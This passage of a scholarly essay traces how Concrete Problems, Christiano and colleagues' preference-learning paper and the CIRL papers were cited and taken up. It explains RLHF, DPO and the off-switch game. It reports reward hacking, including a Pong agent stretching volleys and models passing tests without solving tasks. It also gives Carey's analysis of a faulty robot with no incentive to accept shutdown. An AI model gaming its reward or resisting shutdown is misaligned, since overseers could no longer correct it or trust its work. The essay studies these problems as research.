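Even with uncertain boundaries, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) gives an upper limit on the community's citations of *Concrete Problems*. Each citing paper counts once, however often it mentions the cited work, so the 360 or so formal works from safety organisations can have supplied at most about 360 citations by 22 December 2020, when Riedel and Deibel published the database.

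At most 360 of the citations that Google Scholar showed at that point came from safety organisations. At least half therefore came from elsewhere if the total was 720, and at least three quarters if it was 1,440.

The missing figure is C, a Google Scholar count dated near the end of 2020. Riedel and Deibel's spreadsheet is the obvious place to look for it, because they collected Google Scholar counts for nearly everything they listed. The later total of 3,661 can't be used instead, because it includes almost five more years of citations. Spreading that total evenly over the years isn't safe either. If yearly citations rose over time, the resulting 2020 count would be too high and the safety community's share would look too small.

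The limit of 360 includes works from early 2016 that could not have cited *Concrete Problems* and works on policy or decision theory that had little reason to, but it leaves out work by safety researchers outside safety organisations. Of the database's 82 formal papers on technical safety for 2020, only 50 came from safety organisations. If the same proportion held for all formal works since 2016, the total would be about 590. Counting every item in the database, whatever its format or date, gives about 930.

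ETO's much broader definition removes the limit altogether, since ETO's *AI safety* gives an estimate of 31,270 articles for 2017 to 2022.

| Who counts as the safety community | Works | Count above which most citations came from outside |
|---|---|---|
| The 17 safety organisations | About 360 | 720 |
| The same, with an allowance for papers from elsewhere | About 590 | 1,180 |
| Everything in the database | About 930 | 1,860 |
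| Everyone whose work fits ETO's definition | 31,270 | 62,540 |

The last row covers two years too many, but this hardly matters because its threshold is more than twelve times the highest total reported for *Concrete Problems*. On ETO's definition, the community could therefore have supplied every citation. The first three rows are closer to what most people mean by the safety community. A count above 1,860 would settle the question for all three, but if the count were between 720 and 1,860, the answer would depend on the definition.

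The database is also less complete for 2020 than for earlier years. Its count of technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Riedel and Deibel could not fully explain the drop, but they suspected that the database was still missing some recent papers. Adding 23 papers to match 2019 would raise the first threshold only from 720 to 766.

### The objection that most citations are a courtesy

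Both early papers on uncertainty cite *Concrete Problems* in their introductions. A sceptic could argue that most papers citing it do the same, adding a polite line about why reliability matters before presenting research that would have been done anyway. If so, thousands of citations might reflect very little influence.

One way to test the objection is to ask what each paper would lose without the citation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues would lose a reference for a claim that few readers would dispute. Hendrycks and Gimpel would lose the only source for their remark about AI safety, but they would still have Goodfellow and colleagues to support their point about overconfidence, and their method and results would not change. The objection therefore seems right, at least about the technical content of these two papers.

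But we can learn something about the audience from the citations. Hendrycks and Gimpel had a good practical reason for their work, since a medical model that doesn't flag its doubtful diagnoses can hurt patients. They mention this first, then give AI safety as a more general and more important reason. *Concrete Problems* had appeared only four months earlier, yet they evidently expected machine learning researchers to accept this second reason. Even when a courtesy citation is poor evidence that a paper changed the citing researchers' work, it is decent evidence that they knew of the paper and thought it respectable.

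Other authors depend on *Concrete Problems* much more heavily. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed safety research. They searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science by keyword and found 2,666 papers. To catch influential work that such a search would miss, they also followed the citations around 11 well-known papers, including *Concrete Problems*, and found another 117. Without *Concrete Problems*, their set of papers might have been somewhat different.

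They also cite it in two other places, once as earlier work that separates concrete, near-term problems from long-term existential ones, and once as an example of a literature review of well-established areas. The second use is easy to overlook because *Concrete Problems* is known for its research agenda, but its reference list has at least 170 entries. A newcomer to safe exploration or distribution shift could use it as a reading list, and researchers often cite reviews for that reason alone.

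These examples are too few to show what share of citations are courtesies, but the share probably varies by problem. Researchers studying uncertainty could define their task without *Concrete Problems*, so they had little need to cite it except for motivation. Researchers who wanted to measure side effects had far fewer alternatives to the paper.

### Which problems have kept a literature of their own

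Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh narrowed their results to 383 papers and sorted them by which of eight types of risk each paper addressed. Most of the five problems roughly correspond to one of these types.

| Rank by number of papers | Type of risk | Closest of the five problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise and outliers | Distribution shift |
| 2 | Lack of monitoring | None |
| 3 | System misspecification | None |
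| 4 | Lack of control enforcement | Scalable oversight, reward hacking |
| 5 | Unsafe exploration | Safe exploration |
| 6 | Adversarial attacks | None |
| 7 | Distributions that change over time | Distribution shift |
| 8 | Undesirable behaviour | Reward hacking |

The pairings in the last column are approximate, and the ranking depends on how the reviewers chose papers. They kept only papers that gave the need for safe AI as part of their motivation, and many researchers who study adversarial examples may never mention safety. That may be why adversarial attacks rank sixth here, although they dominated the robustness clusters that CSET found.

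Distribution shift still has the largest literature, which now includes landmark papers of its own. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who chose representative works by citation count, name Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper as one of two on noise and outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their method as a baseline that was still hard to beat. Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, so this is partly his judgement of his own work. But other researchers had adopted the method quickly. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses it as the standard of comparison and reports a large improvement on it.

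The 2017 paper also shows how researchers in a field can stop needing to cite *Concrete Problems*. Hendrycks and Gimpel had cited Amodei and colleagues for the point that classifiers can be confident and wrong. A year later, researchers were citing Hendrycks and Gimpel for much the same point. Deep ensembles have had a similar history. They were still a research topic in October 2025, when *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* cited Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. New researchers can find the motivation, the method and the standard tests in later papers, so this literature can grow without adding many citations to *Concrete Problems*.

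Safe exploration also has a substantial literature. When *Concrete Problems* came out, OpenAI wrote that some of the problems were already going into OpenAI Gym, its collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. One of the two representative works that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list for unsafe exploration is a benchmark for deep reinforcement learning, which is close to the set of test environments that *Concrete Problems* proposed. Amodei co-wrote both, so the benchmark is evidence that the agenda led to further work, but not that it reached anyone new.

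The review has no category for side effects, and CSET's search terms included none for them. CSET searched for "safe exploration", "scalable supervision" (the name for scalable oversight in the abstract of *Concrete Problems*) and two terms close to reward hacking, "wireheading" and "specification gaming". The research on side effects also began with people connected to the paper. *Concrete Problems* thanks Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg for detailed feedback, and in 2018 all three co-wrote a DeepMind paper on measuring and avoiding side effects. Side effects may therefore be the problem with the fewest readers outside the safety community, even though it is the one for which researchers most needed the definition in *Concrete Problems*.

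Reward hacking is harder to place because the review covers agents that bypass their reward signals under both undesirable behaviour, the smallest category, and lack of control enforcement. Much of that work is theoretical, as it was in 2016. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran their search on 1 November 2023 and looked mainly at peer-reviewed papers, so they missed most of the research on reward hacking in language models. Developers now train these models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a model can learn to pass the automated tests without solving the problem.

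Amodei and colleagues thought that engineers could usually correct reward hacking in the simple systems of 2016, but expected it to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex. Reward hacking and the general growth of AI research may help explain the recent rise in citations of *Concrete Problems*, but Google Scholar's totals don't separate citations by problem.

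## Learning from human preferences: from robot simulations to language models

In 2017, a year after *Concrete Problems* listed problems for researchers to work on, Christiano and colleagues published a working method for learning from human preferences, which they tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers can use the method without sharing the concern that led to it. Developers now train chatbots with methods descended from it, so their paper has gained a very different readership since it was published.

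### How the method works

The method trains two neural networks. The first, called the policy, takes in what the agent observes and chooses its actions. The second predicts a reward for each observation and action. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the software discards the pair.
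3. The reward network trains on all the choices so far, and the policy then uses its updated predictions.

To learn from a choice, the reward network has to predict which clip a person will prefer. Christiano and colleagues used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

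P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the network gives the first clip a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is 7.39/10.11, or 73%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, in which case the network's predictions change more.

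Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predictions before training the policy on them.

They also allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71%, and no prediction can go above 95%. To save people's time, they trained several reward networks and asked people only about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. This was a crude way to choose questions, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

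### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the agent. They blacked out the score in the Atari games and stopped the robot simulations from ending when a robot fell over, because the ending would have given the agent a hint about the task. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared clips. In a second set of experiments, the researchers themselves taught behaviours for which no reward existed.

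| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, but failed to pass the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflip by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost level for much of the time, though changes of background confused it |

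The backflip, which most people can recognise but would struggle to write a formula for, took less than an hour of human time.

In Enduro, agents trained on human choices beat agents trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns reward, but the contractors gave it credit for getting closer to passing one. These comparisons are fairly rough, because each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs.

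The method was also cheap. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and the agent needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost at about $36 for labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 for computing. Paying a person to score every action would have been too expensive for a system that needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

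"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reported a small case of reward hacking. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. The reward network had captured only part of the goal, and the policy maximised that part. The researchers concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

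### What the method inherited from earlier research

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the basic idea to 2011, when Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns its goal from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. A 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues covered the research up to then.

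Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, and that they collected feedback much as Wilson and colleagues had.

| Work | What the person judges | How the reward is represented | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) | Pairs of whole runs | A weighted sum of hand-coded features | Small problems, such as robots with four degrees of freedom |
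| Wilson and colleagues (2012) | Pairs of short clips | Distance from an unknown target policy | Computer-generated answers only |
| TAMER (Knox and Stone, from 2009) | The agent as it acts, by rating it | A model fitted to the ratings | Tasks that an agent can learn quickly |
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Pairs of clips of one to two seconds | A deep neural network | Less reliable than the true reward on several Atari games |

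"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" scaled up earlier work to more complex tasks. Its simulated robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and its Atari agents worked from screen images without hand-coded features. People compared short clips, which saved time, so the experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as those of Akrour and colleagues but less than ten times as much human time.

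The three conference reviewers of Christiano and colleagues' paper disagreed about the value of its contribution. One thought it was a trivial extension of existing methods. Another called it "rather incremental" and was less enthusiastic because the main novelty might be the use of neural networks. The third wanted to accept the paper and expected it to "get a lot of attention from the community".

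The two critical reviewers had a point that the idea was not new, though Christiano and colleagues had never claimed it as their own. But the scale turned out to matter a great deal. A method that needed hand-coded features would have been hard to apply to language models, because nobody knows how to list the features of a good answer.

### Three periods of citing papers

No known source gives the paper's citations by year. The closest thing to a recent measure of its standing is the *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) from Paper Digest, a New York service that ranks research papers. The March 2026 edition ranks the paper 15th among the most influential papers of NeurIPS 2017, based on citations in research papers and granted patents.

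The ranking compares papers of the same age, but Paper Digest publishes no citation counts with the certificate and doesn't explain how it weighs patents against papers. It also gives an "impact factor" of 9 without defining it. A single rank can't distinguish citations by roboticists from citations by language model researchers, so evidence for a change of audience has to come from the citing papers.

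The citations fall roughly into three periods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the history of the technique similarly, with breaks at 2019 and 2023.

Through 2019, the natural readers of the 2017 paper were deep reinforcement learning researchers, who worked on the same games and simulated robots. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) call it the "direct predecessor" of their work in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Three of the six had also co-written the earlier paper, so this citation is poor evidence that the paper had reached a new audience.

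Ibarz and colleagues wanted to fix two weaknesses of learning from human comparisons. An agent that explores at random produces clips that are too similar for a person to teach it much, and comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour. They therefore started the agent off with recordings of a person playing, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that demands a lot of exploration, agents made no progress from comparisons alone.

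Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) continued this line of research at Berkeley in *PEBBLE*. They credit Christiano and colleagues with bringing preference learning to modern deep networks, but object that the method uses experience inefficiently and so demands too much work from the person comparing clips. In *PEBBLE*, the agent first explores without any reward, which gives the person more varied clips to compare. Whenever the reward network changes, the software recalculates the rewards for all the agent's stored experience so that the agent can learn from it again. Lee and colleagues use the 2017 paper as a method to improve on, which is a more substantial use than a brief mention in an introduction. Their subject is close to that of CSET's reward learning clusters.

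The second period began in 2019, when researchers at OpenAI applied the method to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes its use of human comparisons as "following" Christiano and colleagues. Three of its eight authors had worked on the 2017 paper. People now chose the best of four passages of text, and the reward network scored whole passages.

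The language model already wrote fluent English, and training it on reward alone could ruin that. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, an idea they took from work on music and dialogue by Jaques and colleagues:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the passage, r is the learned reward, π is the model in training and ρ is the original model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the new model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a passage, the penalty lowers that passage's reward by 0.1 × log(100), or about 0.46.

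With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a requested style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries were harder, and even after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The people judging the summaries may have encouraged this by treating copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), worked more closely with the people making the comparisons and got better summaries. People preferred summaries from the team's smaller model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human examples. But when the researchers trained a model too hard to maximise the learned reward, people liked its summaries less, and eventually the reward network tended to give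 higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

They mention the 2017 paper only as an example of human feedback for agents in simulated environments, and they trace their reward modelling approach to "learning to rank", a field that studies how to order search results. But Christiano led the team, so anyone who judged the connection by the citation context alone would badly underestimate it.

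*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) began the third period by introducing InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues as a source for RLHF, and say that researchers originally developed it for simple simulated robots and Atari games. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in data collection.

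After that, researchers with no part in the original work needed to cite a source for RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, worked mainly at Stanford and wanted to make the technique simpler. They started from a known mathematical result. The model that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

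r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The rescaling introduces the term Z(x), which takes a great deal of computation to calculate but depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. Researchers can therefore train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning.

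Rafailov and colleagues kept the comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula, which Christiano and colleagues had taken from earlier work, and dropped the deep reinforcement learning that was new in the 2017 paper. They still cite that paper for RLHF, for general methods of learning from preferences, and as an example of research that estimates a reward first.

The change of period also changes who would count as an outsider. Ibarz and colleagues worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and the first two language model papers came from OpenAI. The 2020 bibliographic database lists DeepMind and OpenAI as safety organisations. A count by employer would therefore assign those three papers to the safety community, and PEBBLE and the Stanford paper to other researchers.

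### How it became the standard reference

Lambert calls the 2017 paper "the primary reference". Its results on large problems are part of the reason. Lee and colleagues list about a dozen earlier works on learning from preferences, but single out Christiano and colleagues for making the approach work with deep networks. For researchers already using such networks, the 2017 paper was the most useful one to build on.

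But other researchers were combining human feedback with deep learning around the same time. Ibarz and colleagues cite a version of TAMER for complex visual inputs and another system for three-dimensional environments, both from 2017. TAMER relied on ratings, which may have held it back. Ziegler and colleagues asked people for numerical scores and found that they could not make fine distinctions consistently, while experiments on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Using comparisons therefore probably helped the method when it was applied to language, though researchers before 2017 had also used them.

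The more important reason seems to be that some of the 2017 paper's authors applied the method to language models themselves. Christiano co-wrote all three OpenAI papers, and the 2017 paper already had authors from more than one laboratory. Ziegler and colleagues cited the 2017 paper for their way of collecting comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues followed Ziegler and colleagues. Once ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, a researcher looking for its origin could follow these references back to 2017 and stop there. When Ouyang and colleagues describe where RLHF came from, they name only Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues, not Akrour, Wilson or Wirth.

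The actual history was less tidy than this. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues, working independently of the OpenAI team, also trained a summarisation model on a reward learned from human ratings. Jaques and colleagues introduced the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original form. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF for language models as combining research on training language models by reinforcement learning with research on learning from preferences. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point to still older origins and warn that costs, rewards and preferences are different concepts with different histories.

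Those who cite Christiano and colleagues' paper as the origin of RLHF are applying a later name to it. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers coined "RLHF" several years after the paper, which used the older term "preference-based reinforcement learning".

The survey by Wirth and colleagues did not become the usual citation, though surveys often do. Ibarz and colleagues cite it for the large body of earlier research. It came out in the same year that the method moved to deep networks, so it did not contain tested instructions for the systems later researchers were building. OpenAI's three later papers on language models would have been even more useful as instructions than the 2017 paper, which suggests that researchers cite that paper largely to mark where the technique began.

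### Whether later authors kept the safety motive

The safety motive takes up very little of the original paper. Christiano and colleagues raise the danger of misalignment in two sentences of their introduction and return to it in their closing lines, where they hope that powerful systems will serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". Nearly everything in between is about clips, networks and scores, so a reader could learn the whole method without forming an opinion on advanced AI. The conference gave the paper keywords for robotics, reinforcement learning, decision and control, game playing, and ranking and preference learning, but none for safety.

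The motive for learning from human preferences was partly practical, because badly written rewards already cause trouble, and partly long-term, because much more capable systems could do serious harm by pursuing the wrong goals. Well-known later works often repeat the practical concern but discuss the long-term one much less.

In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* for the difficulty of writing a reward that makes an agent obey social norms, and they show that human feedback can stop an agent from exploiting a badly written reward. They justify the method by these problems and by the need to save human time. Rafailov and colleagues write that choosing a model's behaviour is crucial to building systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable", but they cite the InstructGPT paper for this.

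Recent textbooks treat the subject similarly. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert writes that RLHF emerged mainly as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify. He presents the 2017 paper as an application to Atari games, and says the field began to change when researchers proposed reward models as a way to study alignment, "rather than just a tool for solving RL problems". He cites a later paper for that change, although Christiano and colleagues had already given misalignment as a reason for their research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook published in August 2026, introduces RLHF as a replacement for hand-written rewards. Its chapter covers reward hacking and safety metrics alongside debugging, and its worked example is an assistant for people who run computer networks.

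Kaufmann and colleagues take the concern more seriously. In their survey, published in a machine learning journal in 2025, they warn that a badly specified reward could lead a care robot to injure somebody. They also cover the debate over whether RLHF solves the problem at all, since an agent might manipulate the person giving feedback or learn to exploit errors in human judgement. Yet they cite *Concrete Problems* for the difficulty of specifying rewards and a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues for the promise of better alignment. They cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues for continuous control and in a discussion of terminology, so even they use it as a source for the technique rather than for the reasons to worry.

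Stiennon and colleagues, part of the original circle, state the long-term motive most plainly. They say that "longer-term concerns" about misalignment are part of the reason for their methods, and that mistakes will become more subtle and more dangerous as AI systems take on important tasks. By the time of InstructGPT, the emphasis had moved towards present uses. Ouyang and colleagues call a model misaligned when it makes up facts, produces toxic text or fails to follow a user's instructions. They also point out that they aligned their model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors, and not with human values in general.

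Some researchers may care about long-term risk but not mention it in a technical paper, where space is limited. Lambert gives misalignment its own section in a later chapter and describes RLHF as a way of studying how to build human values into AI systems. But if a paper cites Christiano and colleagues only as the source of RLHF, the citation is weak evidence that its authors share the original concern.

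An article can also pass on the safety concern without citing the 2017 paper. *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe's history for practitioners, begins with the summarisation and InstructGPT papers and leaves the 2017 paper out of its bibliography. But Wolfe quotes in full the passage on longer-term concerns from Stiennon and colleagues and praises their foresight. His article gives readers a fuller account of the safety motive than the Stanford paper, which does cite the 2017 paper.

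## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: a theory read by roboticists and safety researchers

A year before Christiano and colleagues gave researchers a method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave them mainly a mathematical definition of what it means for a robot to learn what a person wants while the two work together.

The definition modifies inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour, assuming they pursue it well. Two of the four authors, Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel, had co-written early papers on IRL.

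With standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might infer that coffee is valuable and try to get it for itself. Giving the robot the permanent goal of getting the person what they want easily fixes this. A harder problem is that standard IRL assumes the person acts as if no robot were there, which leaves no room for teaching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate.

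### The game and its reduction to one decision maker

The game in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set Θ of reward parameters, where each parameter θ stands for something the human might want
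- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players the same amount for the human's action a_H and the robot's action a_R in state s
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 for later rewards.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, though the robot knows how likely each value was. On every turn, both players act and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both have a reason to, because a robot with a better idea of θ earns more reward for both.

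Cooperative games are usually very hard to solve when the players know different things, and general algorithms for them can take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that CIRL is easier, using an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. Each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "chop tomatoes if you want soup, and spinach if you want salad". The human then applies the rule using θ, which only they know.

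The coordinator is now the only decision maker and faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that cannot fully observe its surroundings. The hidden part has only |S| × |Θ| possible combinations of state and parameter. It also follows that the robot can play optimally using just the current state and the probability it now gives to each θ, without remembering the whole game.

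The reduction assumes that human and robot can agree on their strategies beforehand, which the authors admit is infeasible in reality.

### An example in which teaching pays

Suppose a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items first. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

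If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, they would make two staples. A robot that uses IRL would conclude that θ is below 0.5, take the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that they have no preference and makes 50 of each.

| The person makes | Value now | The robot makes | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
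| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.10 later. Making one of each is better when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92 (about 0.554). Someone acting alone would have a reason to make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a small grid, where a program, rather than a real person, played the human and steered a robot past areas of high and low reward. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did better after a demonstration that visited several good areas than after one that went straight to the best.

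### Readers in human-robot interaction

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered their model as a framework for designing human-robot interaction. The paper's conference keywords were preference learning, game theory and active learning, with no mention of robots or safety.

Hadfield-Menell described the purpose more fully in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for a podcast on existential risk from AI. He called CIRL the simplest case of an "assistance game", in which a machine helps a person whose goal it has to discover. He thought such games could, in the short term, help a company like Facebook give its recommendation system richer goals than the behaviour it can easily measure. He considered them mainly an analytical tool for work on existential risk. He thought building today's systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce that risk, because current methods cannot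 keep track of the right kinds of uncertainty.

He also said that part of the motivation, the limits on how well people can deliberately communicate their goals to a machine, was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015". He was speaking several years later, to an interviewer who had often discussed AI risk with him, but the remark suggests that he had safety researchers in mind as well as the reviewers of a machine learning conference.

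Roboticists were a natural audience, since CSET's research clusters on reward learning are mostly about robots. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combined CIRL with a model of teaching from cognitive science. In its simulation, a person chooses actions partly to show the robot what they want, and the robot interprets those actions with that in mind. If the person could have added spinach but waits instead, the robot infers that they want soup, not salad.

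When there were four possible recipes and the simulated person was fairly rational, the pair cooked the right one 97% of the time under CIRL, compared with 46% under standard IRL. When the person's choices were much noisier, the success rates fell to 29% and 24%. The test also favoured CIRL, because the simulated person behaved just as the robot's model predicted.

Fisac and colleagues expected progress on collaborative robots to help with the long-term problem of giving AI systems human values. They cite *Concrete Problems* on that problem as a reason for the research, and they cite the other bridge paper, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for the game they started from.

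Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve the same kind of game and tested what happens when people don't teach the robot. A robot and a simulated person who taught it made the right recipe together more than 90% of the time. When the simulated person ignored the robot's need to learn, the success rate fell to about 70% if the person was rational and 40% if not. The approach therefore depends on whether real people teach robots, and a small pilot study gave only preliminary evidence that they do.

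Research on coordination between people and AI systems has a looser connection to CIRL. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves did very well together but badly with people, because their strategies relied on a partner who played the same way. In a study with 60 people, agents trained with a model of human play did better than these agents on three of the five kitchen layouts and about as well on the other two.

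Abbeel and Anca Dragan co-wrote both the *Overcooked* paper and the CIRL paper, but the first does not cite the second among its 34 references. In *Overcooked* the agent already knows the goal, delivering soup, and is uncertain only about how its partner will behave, so the coordination researchers may not have needed CIRL's theory of hidden goals. Citation counts don't capture this shared authorship, which a co-authorship network would show.

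### Safety theorists and the off switch

The same four authors soon applied their theory to an older question in AI safety, whether a machine would let people switch it off. A capable system might resist, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once the system is off. Earlier work by Soares and colleagues had tried to make an agent indifferent to being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot instead has a reason to defer to the human, because it is uncertain what the human wants.

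For example, suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the human. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0. If it asks first, and the human always approves good actions and switches the robot off before bad ones, the expected value is 5. Even if the human judges wrongly 20% of the time, the expected value of asking is 3.

If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and asking the same fallible human is worth only 7.5, so the robot goes ahead. It would still defer to a human who never made mistakes, because asking would then be worth 9.5.

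The off-switch game attracted theorists from outside the original group. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it so that chance first decides how useful the robot's action is. It also describes a tradeoff for designers, since a very uncertain robot asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls the original paper seminal but says it lacked a full game-theoretic treatment. It finds the 2017 version artificial and proposes another. To build on the work, these theorists needed only the problem and its assumptions, not a robot or much computing power.

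Carey (2017), funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more serious objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The robot's incentive to defer depends on it having a correct model of what the human might want, but people need an off switch most when part of the design has gone wrong. In one of Carey's examples, the robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. In half of those cases, the faulty robot expects to gain 54 from an action worth −50 to the human.

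No outcome in this example is worth more than 2 to the human. The average result is therefore at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50, or −0.6, whatever the human tells the robot to do. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Programming the robot to always obey the switch raises the average to 0.9, unless the robot can avoid situations where the switch works.

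Carey objects that designers are unlikely to get right everything the theorems assume, though he does not dispute the original mathematics. His objection seems correct for any system complicated enough to need an off switch.

### What a reader could do with each paper

No known source gives citation counts for the CIRL and preference-learning papers from the same database on the same date, so their totals can't be properly compared. Indirect evidence suggests, though, that preference learning had much wider influence. Developers train chatbots with methods descended from it, while Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, still described assistance games as a poorly studied way of training AI assistants.

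Preference learning appealed to roboticists too, so the subject alone doesn't explain the difference. When a student presented the paper by Christiano and colleagues in a 2023 robot learning course at the University of Texas at Austin, the opening question was how to get robots to do what we want.

A better explanation is that the paper by Christiano and colleagues was easier to build on. Its readers could take an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and an Atari game, collect some comparisons, and train an agent to measure against other people's results. To build a working robot from the CIRL paper, a reader first had to list the possible goals, specify how people behave and solve a POMDP. The paper included an approximate algorithm, but it was for simple rewards, and the authors had tried it only on their grid.

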